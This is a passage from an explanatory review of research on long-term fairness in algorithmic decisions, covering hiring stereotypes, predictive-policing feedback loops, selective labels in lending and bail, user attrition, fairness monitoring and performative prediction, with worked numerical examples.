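| First cohort under the rule | 27% | 33% |
| Second cohort | 22% | 37% |
| Third cohort | 20% | 40% |
| Steady state | 20% | 48% |
| Group a, throughout | 80% | 48% |

With the $10,000 job, parity makes the stereotype worse. Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium, in which employers correctly believe that group b is less qualified, and their lower standard for the group keeps it less qualified. If the government withdrew the parity rule, employers would go back to refusing people with unclear results, and group b would lose its gains.

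With the $6,000 job, the same rule ends the stereotype. Fewer members of group a train, so employers need to hire less than a third of the failing applicants from group b to match group a's rate. Training is still worthwhile for many members of group b, and the groups converge. The government could then drop the rule without changing hiring.

More generally, Coate and Loury prove that parity ends stereotypes if employers always hire fewer people when they raise the standard, even after workers adjust their training. As a rough guide, they suggest that this happens when the test barely distinguishes trained workers from untrained ones, or when training would not be worth its cost to the average worker even with the best incentives. The $6,000 job fits the second case, since training costs $5,000 on average and is never worth more than $4,800.

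A payment to workers is often a safer remedy. In the $10,000 example, a $1,000 bonus for members of group b who get the job would raise the share who train from 40% to 44%. That is just enough for employers to start hiring people with unclear results, which makes training far more valuable. The government could then phase out the bonus, and 80% of group b would continue to train. A large payment to employers could backfire as parity did, by leading them to lower their standards too far. But if employers hire nobody from a group, a bonus for getting the job gives no one a reason to train. Coate and Loury think a hiring requirement may then be the only way to make progress.

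These findings also depend on the contracts available. If workers could post a $10,000 bond and forfeit it if they turned out to be untrained, employers would have no reason to refuse people with unclear results, and the stereotype could not persist.

### A temporary rule at the point of entry

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about parity. In its model, workers start in a temporary labour market and later move to a permanent one. Parity applies only in the temporary market, and permanent employers hire based on individual records.

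The two groups have the same range of ability, but training costs more for members of a group with a worse reputation. A group's reputation is the share of its members who have recently done good work. The difference in training costs represents unequal access to resources. This creates a feedback loop, in which decisions change the population that later decisions are based on. If few members of a group get good jobs, the next generation finds it harder to qualify for them.

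A single training standard can preserve this gap indefinitely. Employers treat equally trained applicants alike, but a member of group b needs more ability than a member of group a to afford the same training. Under parity, employers set a lower training standard for group b, so that equally able people in both groups can enter. More members of group b then build good records, the group's reputation improves, and training becomes cheaper for the next generation. The standards move closer together until the parity rule no longer affects hiring.

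Hu and Chen prove that this process leads to a single steady state in which the groups have equal outcomes. They first show that a gap in qualifications leads to a smaller gap in good work, because effort and luck also matter. For example, a 20-point gap in the share of qualified workers might become a 12-point gap in the share doing good work. They then show that this smaller gap does not grow again when reputation affects the next generation's training. If it stays at 12 points, the qualification gap shrinks by 40% per generation.

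The second step is weaker than the first. Hu and Chen infer it from equal representation at the point of entry, which ensures that a group's reputation reflects how well its workers perform. But equal representation does not limit how strongly reputation affects training. If a 12-point gap in reputation led to a 30-point gap in qualifications, the gap between the groups would widen. The theorem therefore also requires the assumption that training does not respond too sharply to reputation.

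Parity does not produce a patronizing equilibrium here because employers can see how much training each applicant has. A lower standard for group b still excludes people with no training, whereas Coate and Loury's employers must admit people who failed the test. Permanent employers also require a good record from everyone.

Hu and Chen also prove that parity makes some people better off and nobody worse off than a single standard would, when permanent employers want more skilled workers than they can find and wages have reached their maximum. Parity excludes some less able members of group a from the temporary market, but they would never have won permanent jobs. The comparison seems to leave out the pay they lose by not getting temporary jobs.

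Hu and Chen judge the rule by its long-term outcome and acknowledge that hiring may violate both individual and group fairness before that outcome is reached.

### Meeting the metric without closing the gap

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, modelled repeated decisions using four probabilities for each group. Each is the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given whether they are qualified now and whether they are accepted. "Qualified" can mean able to repay a loan or able to do a job. The model does not include people's reasons for training or saving.

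If q is the share of a group that is qualified now, the share in the next round is

q′ = q × S + (1 − q) × B

where S is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified and B is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified. Both depend on how many people the decision-maker accepts.

Suppose a lender satisfies equalized odds in every round by accepting 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in both groups. The groups differ only in how much acceptance helps them.

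| Chance of being qualified next round | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, accepted | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Qualified, rejected | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unqualified, accepted | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In group a, S = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 and B = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The share of qualified people stops changing when as many people become qualified as cease to be, so that (1 − q) × B = q × (1 − S). This gives

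q = B/(B + 1 − S) = 0.18/0.34 ≈ 53%

In group b, S = 0.68 and B = 0.14, so the steady state is 0.14/0.46, or about 30%. If both groups start at 50%, group b falls to 41% after one round and 34% after three, while the other group rises to 51% and then 52%. The gap eventually approaches 23 points, even though the lender meets the metric in every round.

The starting point has no lasting effect in this example. If both groups had group a's chances but started at 60% and 20%, the gap would shrink by about a third each round and fall to 5 points after five rounds. The lasting gap comes from what happens to people after they get a loan. For example, members of group b might be less likely to stay qualified because they have less savings or less secure jobs.

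A different decision rule could make the share of qualified people equal in the two groups. But even if the lender accepted everyone in group b, that group's share would only rise to 50%. To equalise the groups at that level, the lender would also have to accept fewer people in group a. Zhang and colleagues prove that when two groups' chances differ enough, no choice of thresholds can make their shares equal.

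They also prove that increasing any of the four chances raises a group's steady state. This supports structural interventions, such as help for borrowers who run into difficulty. In the example, raising the chance for qualified, accepted members of group b from 0.7 to 0.9 would lift the group's steady state from 30% to 47%. Raising the chance for unqualified, accepted members from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift it only to 36%, because the lender accepts few unqualified people.

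### Does acceptance help or discourage people?

Acceptance gives everyone in the example a better chance of being qualified next time. Zhang and colleagues call this a "leg-up" effect. In other settings, people may make less effort once accepted, which the researchers call a "lack of motivation" effect.

Whether a fairness rule narrows or widens a gap between groups can depend on whether acceptance mainly helps people qualify or discourages them. Suppose qualified people have the same distribution of test scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people, but one group has lower chances of becoming or staying qualified. Zhang and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity then never widen the gap if acceptance helps people qualify, and never narrow it if acceptance discourages them. Both rules shift acceptances towards the group with fewer qualified members, so more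 people in that group are helped or discouraged.

The results change if the test is biased. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way, but unqualified members of one group tend to score lower than unqualified members of the other. If acceptance makes people more likely to be qualified later, and the decision-maker gains enough from each qualified person, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates without reversing it, while demographic parity may narrow or reverse it. If the groups would have ended up equal without a fairness rule, imposing either rule makes them unequal whenever their score distributions differ.

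All these theorems assume that each decision rule leads to only one steady state, but Zhang and colleagues' own simulations show that a population may never reach one. Using COMPAS data, they tried many combinations of probabilities for how jailing people with high predicted risk would affect later reoffending. In 29% of the combinations in which jail made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept rising and falling. A high rate can lead to more jailing, which lowers the rate and so leads to less jailing in the next round.

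They also simulated lending to Black and white borrowers with the 2003 credit scores. Demographic parity generally brought the groups' repayment rates closer together than equal opportunity did, and in some cases equal opportunity widened the gap. The scores were real, but the researchers chose the probabilities that borrowers would become or stay able to repay. They say these probabilities are extremely hard to measure in practice and that small changes to them can reverse a conclusion.

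### More loans, worse credit

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues at Google ran the lending model of Liu and colleagues over many steps instead of one. The same person could apply again later, as team member Srinivasan explains in the blog post *ML-fairness-gym* (2020). The researchers compared a bank that maximised profit with one that did so under an equal opportunity constraint.

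The equal opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group. Over the simulation, it made many more loans to that group than the profit-maximising bank did, but the gap in credit scores between the groups widened. Srinivasan says one could therefore argue that either bank was better for the group, depending on whether loans or credit scores are the better measure of welfare.

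*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) later made this choice explicit. Its lending simulation has one version that aims for equal average wealth between groups and another that aims for equal opportunity, because these goals can conflict.

D'Amour and colleagues also found that equal opportunity at every step does not produce equal opportunity overall. In a made-up example, a bank approves half of all applicants who would repay in the first year and 90% in the second.

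| Repayers approved | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The bank passes the test each year, but over the two years a repayer in group b has a much lower chance of getting a loan. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. It happens here because most of group b's repayers applied in the stricter year. A regulator enforcing equal opportunity therefore has to specify the period over which the bank must achieve it.

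Another of the team's simulations concerned college admissions, where applicants can pay to raise their test scores. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024), which uses a similar simulation, lists three measures from the original work for each group: how much members pay on average to get in, how many of them the college admits, and what share it admits of those who would succeed. The cost matters because a college may respond to inflated scores by raising the score it requires. If ten extra points cost a rich applicant $500 and a poor applicant the equivalent of $1,000, requiring ten more points adds $500 to the difference between what they pay. The college might still admit the same people, so its admission rates would not reflect the added cost.

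### From college to work

One institution's fairness rule may also affect how the next institution treats people. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2019) models a college that admits students based on a noisy entrance exam and an employer who then hires from its graduates. The employer knows each graduate's group and uses it, along with any college grades, to estimate the person's ability.

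Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group a are able, compared with 20 of 100 in group b. A college admits everyone who passes its exam. In both groups, 80% of able applicants pass, as do 10% of the others. The college admits 45 people from group a, of whom 40 are able, and 24 from group b, of whom 16 are able. An employer who wants at least a 60% chance that a recruit is able will hire all of them, since the chance is 89% for group a and 67% for group b. An able applicant in either group then has an 80% chance of getting into college and being hired.

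This equality disappears when the employer uses grades. Suppose 80% of able students and 40% of the others get good grades. Among students with poor grades, those from group a still have a 73% chance of being able and those from group b have a 40% chance, so the employer hires only those from group a. An able applicant's overall chance of being hired remains 80% in group a but falls to 64% in group b.

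Kannan and co-authors prove that a college that reports no grades can give equally able people in both groups the same chance of being hired. It can also give the employer reason to ignore group membership. Under conditions they consider reasonable, the college can achieve neither goal if its grades carry any information. Without grades, however, able students lose a way to distinguish themselves.

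### Choosing for the next generation

An institution that plans far enough ahead may favour disadvantaged applicants even if it does not care about equality. In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Heidari and Kleinberg (2021) study a society that allocates opportunities, such as college places, to maximise their total benefit. A place benefits the student and can also raise the family's social status, which improves the prospects of the student's children.

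Suppose a college has one place and two applicants, one from a high-status family with an 80% chance of graduating and one from a low-status family with a 70% chance. If the college cares only about the current generation, it will choose the high-status applicant. But suppose graduating would also give the low-status family high status, raising a future child's chance of graduating from 60% to 80%. The other family will have high status either way. Choosing the low-status applicant then produces 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.84 extra graduates over two generations, compared with 0.8 for the high-status applicant.

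Heidari and Kleinberg call this a form of socioeconomic affirmative action and show that it can be temporary or persistent, depending on the model's structure. In the example, the preference would end by itself if every family eventually moved up, but it would continue if high-status families sometimes fell back. It would also disappear if the college gave the next generation half as much weight, since the low-status applicant would then count for only 0.77. The argument supports preferences by family status and applies to race only to the extent that race and status overlap.

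### Why the models disagree

Whether a temporary preference can have permanent effects depends on the model. In Coate and Loury's model, the same training costs and test can support either a high or a low rate of training, so a temporary push can move a group from one to the other. Raab and Liu similarly attribute lasting gaps to unequal starting conditions in separate communities, without assuming that the groups are inherently different. In the example where the groups settle at 53% and 30%, each group has only one steady state, so group b would drift back to 30% after any temporary measure ended. A permanent improvement in this example would require a permanent change in the decision rule or in people's circumstances.

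The models also differ in what they assume later employers look at. Hu and Chen's permanent employers consider only a worker's own record, so success in a temporary job carries over. The employer in Kannan and co-authors' model treats group membership as evidence about ability, so fair admissions lose some of their benefit at the next stage. Laws against using race or sex in hiring make Hu and Chen's assumption more realistic, although employers may still be able to infer group membership from other information.

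Researchers also disagree about how people respond to seeing others in their group succeed. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) examines several institutions choosing from the same pool of applicants, all using a policy that weighs fairness against the quality of the people they select. The policy achieves its long-term fairness targets if selecting members of a minority group always encourages more of them to apply. Under a stricter assumption about who counts as a role model, the same policy can discourage members of the group until none apply. The institutions might prevent this by coordinating their selections, but competing employers who did so could face charges of collusion.

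Very little of this work tests the assumptions that drive its results. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) write in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that researchers typically build a model for one domain, show that a biased policy causes unfairness over time, and propose a fairer one. They also note a practical reason for studying only one round, since other influences may outweigh the effect of the decisions over longer periods. A recession, for example, could change repayment rates more than any lending rule. Long-run models are therefore better at showing which facts matter, such as whether rejected applicants recover, than at predicting the size of a gap in twenty years.

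## How do decisions change the data used to check fairness?

Earlier decisions shape the data that banks and courts can use to measure the effects of their decisions, which makes the long-run models more important. Police find crime where they patrol, banks learn about repayment only from people they approve, and companies collect data only from customers who stay. An analyst can therefore calculate a fairness metric correctly from the available data and still get the wrong answer.

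### Records that follow patrols

Some US police departments have used software such as PredPol to choose where to patrol, based on past crime records. Some of those records come from residents' calls, and others from crimes officers discovered on patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) show in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* how the records from patrols can mislead the software.

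Their model has one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each district. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that colour to the urn. On average, the officer therefore patrols each district in proportion to its recorded crime.

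Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in either district, but the police start with 60 records from A and 40 from B because they used to patrol A more. Each day they send one officer to A or B, dividing patrols in proportion to the records. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer makes about 600 patrols in A and 400 in B, and discovers about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. District A still has about 60% of the records. An audit that compared patrols with recorded crime would find that they match, although A should get only half the patrols.

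More data will not correct the error. Ensign and colleagues show that district A's long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting records. If A starts with 60 records and the other district with 40, A's share usually ends up between 50% and 70%. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely.

The error grows much faster if the police send every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, which is how the researchers describe PredPol's daily use. District A then gets all 1,000 patrols and 100 new records, so its share of the records rises to 80%. Nobody discovers any crime in B, which seems to confirm the forecast.

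Even when patrols are allocated in proportion to recorded crime, a slight difference in crime rates makes the allocation increasingly lopsided. If a patrol discovers a crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district should get about 52% of patrols. In the model it eventually gets nearly all of them, because its extra records bring more patrols, which then record more crime.

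The researchers correct for this by discarding records of discovered crimes in proportion to each district's share of patrols. If A gets 60% of patrols, the police discard 60% of the records from patrols there and 40% of those from B. In the example, they would keep 24 of A's 60 new records and 24 of B's 40, correctly showing equal crime. The method needs some patrols in both districts, because if A gets all of them, the police discard every record from A and have none from B.

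Ensign and colleagues tested the model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For the two districts with the most recorded incidents, they calculated that the first should get 56.7% of patrols. Without the correction, the model ended up sending every patrol there. Residents' reports reduce the problem considerably. If these reports and incidents discovered by police count equally, the formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols.

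That result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, but the researchers acknowledge evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they make arrests more readily in one district, adjusting for the number of patrols will not remove that bias.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

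A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It does not affect a test of demographic parity, which needs only the decisions, but it is a serious problem for a test of equal opportunity, which also needs the outcomes.

Suppose a bank approves 40 of 100 applicants and 32 of them repay. Anywhere from none to all of the 60 refused applicants might also have repaid, so the true positive rate could be anything from 35% (32 of 92) to 100% (32 of 32). Looking only at borrowers does not help. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that everyone in that sample got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100% in every group and the gap between groups is always zero.

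Testing a new rule on an earlier lender's borrowers can also mislead. In the next example, each group has 100 people who would repay, 50 with strong applications and 50 with borderline ones. The old lender approved everyone with a strong application but was harsher on borderline applicants from group b, the disadvantaged group.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Strong repayers with an old loan | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
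| Borderline repayers with an old loan | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of strong applicants the new rule approves | 100% | 100% |
| Share of borderline applicants the new rule approves | 60% | 10% |
| True positive rate among old borrowers | 68 of 80 (85%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| True positive rate among everyone who would repay | 80 of 100 (80%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

The new rule passes a test of equal opportunity on the old lender's data, but applicants in group b who would repay are much less likely to get a loan than those in group a. The test doesn't detect this gap because most of the borderline applicants in group b who would repay are missing from the data.

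*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proves that if past decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt, a rule that satisfies equal opportunity on the resulting data will disadvantage the same group again. The result holds under certain conditions on the groups' scores.

They also describe a remedy, giving more weight to the kinds of people the data underrepresent. If the bank's application records show that the old lender approved one in five borderline applicants from group b, each of those approved can count as five applicants. This gives the correct rate of 55%.

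The remedy works only if the approved borderline applicants were typical of the rest, given what the bank has on record. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, give the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment against them, even when the scoring model recommends approval. If the bank's data do not include the judgment, reweighting cannot correct for its effect on who was approved.

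A bank could instead predict the missing outcomes, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that this adds an error equal to the rejection rate times the average prediction error among rejected applicants. Suppose a bank rejects 30% of group a and 60% of group b, and its predictions understate rejected applicants' chances of repaying by 10 percentage points in both groups. The bank will then underestimate the share of people able to repay by 3 points in group a and 6 in group b. Its estimate of the gap between the groups will be off by 3 points, even though the predictions are equally biased for both.

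The most reliable check is to approve some applicants at random. Lenders rarely do this because many of those loans are likely to lose money, but Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from one lender. They found that testing scoring methods only on previously accepted customers gave misleading results. They measured accuracy and profit rather than fairness, but a fairness test on the same customers would also leave out rejected applicants.

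Researchers can sometimes draw conclusions without knowing anything about the missing outcomes. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show how to tell whether an existing algorithm could offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity under some pattern of missing outcomes. If it could not, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

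### How large is the error in practice?

Kallus and Zhou examined New York City's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched people they considered suspicious. They trained a model on records of these stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the race and location of the city's residents. The estimated rate remained 11% for white people but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

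These estimates assume that people the police stopped resembled other residents of the same race and precinct. That is doubtful, since the model's inputs included the officers' reasons for suspicion. The study shows that a metric can change substantially when the population changes, but the figures for the whole city are rough.

Bail decisions offer a better test because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used 595,186 cases and 268 judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because no judge released everyone, they looked at how outcomes changed from stricter to more lenient judges and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where every outcome would be known. For example, if 20% of released defendants miss court or are rearrested when judges release 70%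 of defendants, and 24% do when judges release 80%, a straight line gives 32% when judges release everyone.

They applied this method to an algorithm they had trained without using race. It recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants who would have behaved the same way. A naive estimate based only on released defendants was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels caused little error in this case.

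One likely reason is that New York judges released 73% of defendants, which left relatively few outcomes missing. A lender that approves only a fifth of applicants is missing a much larger share. Few lenders can use the same method, because it requires randomly assigning applicants to decision-makers who differ in leniency. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) later used the bail data to train algorithms that correct for the missing outcomes.

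### People who leave

Speech recognition often works less well for people with minority accents. If they give up on a product, they stop supplying data to it, and the next version may serve them even worse. In Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues' *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), the number of users from a group in the next round is

N′ = N × ν(R) + b

where N is the current number, R is the group's error rate, ν(R) is the share who stay at that error rate, and b is the number of newcomers.

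Suppose 1,000 people from each group join every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals that group's error rate. A group's size settles when departures equal arrivals, at 1,000 divided by its error rate. The table shows three versions of a product.

| Error rate, group a | Error rate, group b | Users, group a | Users, group b | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 6,667 | 6,667 | 15% |
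| 10% | 20% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 13% |
| 5% | 30% | 20,000 | 3,333 | 9% |

A company that trains its model to minimise average error has a reason to move down the table, because group a supplies more of the data each time. The average error falls partly because members of group b have left. Comparing the groups would reveal the problem, but many online services do not know which groups their users belong to.

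Even a comparison by group can be wrong if the worst-served members leave first. Suppose half of group b have strong accents and an error rate of 50%, while the rest have mild accents and an error rate of 10%. The group's average error rate is 30%. After one round of departures with no newcomers, the average among those who remain falls to 24%, although the product has not improved for anyone.

The groups can become unequal even if they start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that initially got similar accuracy from one model. Random differences gave one group slightly more data, and the model adapted to that group. After 500 rounds, the other group had almost disappeared.

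They also asked crowdworkers to retype tweets in African American English or standard American English with help from an autocomplete system. They collected 1,000 responses, including whether each person would keep using the system, and used the answers to simulate users staying or leaving over many rounds. Estimated retention for African American English was about 70% with ordinary training and 85% with a method that gives more weight to badly served users. The researchers inferred departures from the workers' answers rather than observing them, and they assigned the dialects instead of recruiting people who spoke them.

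Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) prove in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that once a group's share of users starts to fall, it can keep falling even under demographic parity, equal opportunity or a single threshold for all groups. This happens when errors drive people away and the decision-maker minimises average error, because a shrinking group has less influence on each new decision rule.

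Zhang and colleagues propose equalising whatever makes people leave. If errors drive people away, equal error rates keep each group's share of users in line with its share of newcomers. If refusals drive them away, as they might in lending, then by the same reasoning refusal rates should be equal, which is demographic parity. A company therefore has to know why people leave before it can choose the metric, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this information is often incomplete. They tested the idea only on simulated departures.

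### Monitoring after deployment

Long-run forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions, so it makes sense to keep checking a system while it is in use. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, designed a program called a runtime monitor to do this. In their lending example, the monitor estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores. After each application, it receives the person's group and score, the bank's decision and whether any loan was repaid, and updates a range of likely values for the gap. It does not need to know how the bank makes decisions.

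An ordinary average would be out of date because past loans have changed the scores. The monitor therefore uses a change function, a formula for how much each event moves a group's average. Suppose the observed scores are 610, 590 and 600, and the group's average fell by 10 points after each of the first two observations. Adding back the earlier falls gives 610, 600 and 620, which average 610. Subtracting the total fall of 20 points gives a current estimate of 590, compared with an ordinary average of 600.

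At any given time, the range contains the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. If δ is 0.05, the probability is at least 95%. The guarantee applies to each check separately, so 1,000 checks at that setting could produce up to 50 wrong ranges on average.

The range narrows slowly as data accumulate. On a ten-point credit scale, the formula gives a margin of about 1.9 points either way after 1,000 applicants from each group, and 0.19 after 100,000. In simulations, the monitor tracked the true gap well and took about three microseconds per update.

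The guarantee holds only if the change function is correct. If scores fall steadily by 40 points for a reason the function omits, such as a recession or the effect of refusals, the monitor's estimate will fall by only about 20, and its range will keep narrowing around the wrong number. The lending models differ on these effects, so a bank may not know which function to use.

The monitor also assumes that it observes a random member of each group and that borrowers repay or default immediately. Real defaults can take years, and people who have stopped applying do not appear in the data. Henzinger and colleagues built a second monitor for problems like patrol allocation, which compares the chances of discovering an incident in two places. It requires the total number of incidents in each place, including undiscovered ones, and a police department does not have that total.

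## Can a decision system be trained for long-run fairness?

Monitoring can show a bank that the gap between two groups is growing, but the bank still has to find a better rule. Several research teams have therefore tried to train decision systems on both the immediate and later effects of decisions.

Most of them describe the problem as a Markov decision process. In lending, as Gohar and colleagues set it out, the state is the situation the bank faces, such as applicants' incomes, and the action is to accept or reject. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The reward is what the bank earns in that round. "Markov" means that the next state depends on nothing earlier than the current one. The bank looks for the decision rule with the highest expected value of

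Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward in round t, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a bank expects to lose $50 on a loan to someone with a 70% chance of repaying. One loan would raise that chance to 90%, and the bank would then expect to earn $50 a year. A bank that considers only this year refuses. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, three years of lending are worth −50 + 0.9 × 50 + 0.81 × 50 = $35.50, so a bank that plans ahead approves. When the transition rule is unknown, researchers usually turn to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out decisions, observes what follows and adjusts how it decides.

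Nothing in this set-up requires the bank to be fair. One remedy is to limit the gap between the groups in every round, for instance by requiring that their true positive rates never differ by more than five percentage points. Another is to limit the gap in cumulative results. Return parity requires the two groups' total expected rewards to be nearly equal, where the reward can be a benefit to applicants instead of profit. But a cumulative limit lets the bank favour group a this year and group b next year, which does little for the people it refused this year.

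The result also depends on how yearly figures are combined. One bank described earlier met equal opportunity in each year but not over the two years together. Its yearly gaps add up to zero, which hides the two-year gap. The long-term benefit rate, another measure in Gohar and colleagues' survey, reveals that gap because it divides all approved repayers by all repayers across both years.

Researchers can also set a fairness target for the steady state and leave open how the population gets there.

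### When a model changes its own data

Performative prediction is a related framework for cases in which deploying a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. They define the model's performative risk as its average loss on that distribution:

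PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(Z; θ)]

Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss from the model's prediction for that person. In ordinary machine learning the data distribution is fixed, but here θ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data.

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose a group's default rate is 10% plus half of whatever rate the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% default. If it retrains and predicts 15%, then 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 20%, which matches the actual default rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces.

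A stable model may still be a bad one. Measured by squared error, the stable model here has a loss of 0.16. If the bank predicted no defaults and set its interest rates accordingly, the prediction would be wrong, but only 10% of customers would default, half as many as under the stable model, and the loss would be 0.10. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable points to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model. Coate and Loury's employers were in the same position when their low opinion of group b discouraged its members from training.

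Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function has a suitable shape and the population does not react too strongly to changes in the model. Otherwise it can cycle. Suppose the bank helped its riskiest customers, so that the default rate was 30% minus the predicted rate. Retraining on the latest data would then alternate between 10% and 20%, whereas averaging over all past rounds would settle at 15%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves much more generally that an online algorithm reaches stability, however the population reacts, if its average shortfall against the best single model in hindsight shrinks to zero. A stable model can still be unfair. Two groups with the same 10% starting rate could settle at different default rates because one has smaller savings to absorb higher interest, and the predictions would be calibrated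 for both.

### Choosing a rule by its steady state

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, propose finding one decision rule that leads to a fair steady state and then keeping it. For each group, their method needs the chance that a person with a given credit score would repay. It also needs the chance of moving from that score to every other score after a repayment, a default or a refusal. A computer can then work out where any proposed rule would lead. If μ lists the share of a group at each score and P holds the chances of moving between scores under the rule, the steady state satisfies

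μ = μP

A standard theorem guarantees that the group reaches this one steady state from any starting point if people can eventually get from any score to any other and do not move in a fixed cycle. The computer searches over approval probabilities for each score and group. In the main experiment, the goal was the highest steady-state profit with an equal opportunity gap of at most one percentage point.

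A bank with only two credit scores, low and high, shows the idea. Suppose 10% of people with a high score drop to a low one each year. A low-score applicant who gets a loan has a 30% chance of moving up in group a but only 15% in group b, and anyone the bank refuses stays low. If the bank approves a share t of low-score applicants and each has a chance u of moving up, the share of the group with a high score settles at

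tu/(tu + 0.1)

Approving half of the low-score applicants in each group leads to 60% in group a and 43% in group b. Approving half in group a and all in group b leads to 60% in both. Rateike and colleagues point out that if no rule meets a goal under a given set of assumptions, no other search method will find one.

A one-off subsidy cannot change a group's only steady state, but it can help the group reach it sooner. Under the second rule, a grant that lifted group b to 60% would close the gap immediately and permanently. Rateike and colleagues therefore suggest using subsidies to protect people while a long-term rule takes effect.

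They tested the method on US credit scores, divided into four categories, and assumed that repayment tends to raise a score while default leaves it unchanged. The chosen rule reached the same fair steady state from every starting population they tried. In that state, it earned only slightly less than a bank that maximised profit in each round. A bank that retrained in each round with a fairness penalty met the goal by lending to everyone. When the researchers added advice that helped refused applicants qualify next time, the share of likely repayers who got loans rose from about 81% to 94%.

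Those results assume that the bank knows the transition rule. In a second experiment, based on the COMPAS data, the computer had to estimate it.

| How the computer learned the transition rule | Equal opportunity gap at the steady state | Average gap over 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| It was given the true rule | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| From past records | 7.0 points | 6.5 points |
| From its own new decisions | 8.0 points | 7.7 points |
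| From past records, then new decisions | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |

With past records alone, the gap was seven times the permitted size. Small errors in the transition rule lead to errors in the predicted steady state. In the two-score example, if the true chance of moving up in group b were 12% instead of 15%, the group would settle at 55% instead of 60%.

Two hundred rounds can also take a long time. Rateike and colleagues note that common datasets record reoffending over two years, that a degree takes three to six years, and that a loan can last thirty. In the 2023 workshop version of the same paper, they compared their equal opportunity rule with one that maximised people's ability to repay. The second rule produced a smaller equal opportunity gap for about the first 40 rounds and a much larger one after that. Even if each round took only a year, a regulator judging by the current gap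 would have preferred the second rule for about 40 years.

### Parity in loans or parity in wealth

The choice of target matters as much as the method of reaching it. *Simulating Eutopia* simulates lending to 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Their starting data come from a public income dataset in which women are poorer. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. A default costs the lender money but leaves the borrower no worse off. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has recently had more approvals, so the lender's rule affects who applies.

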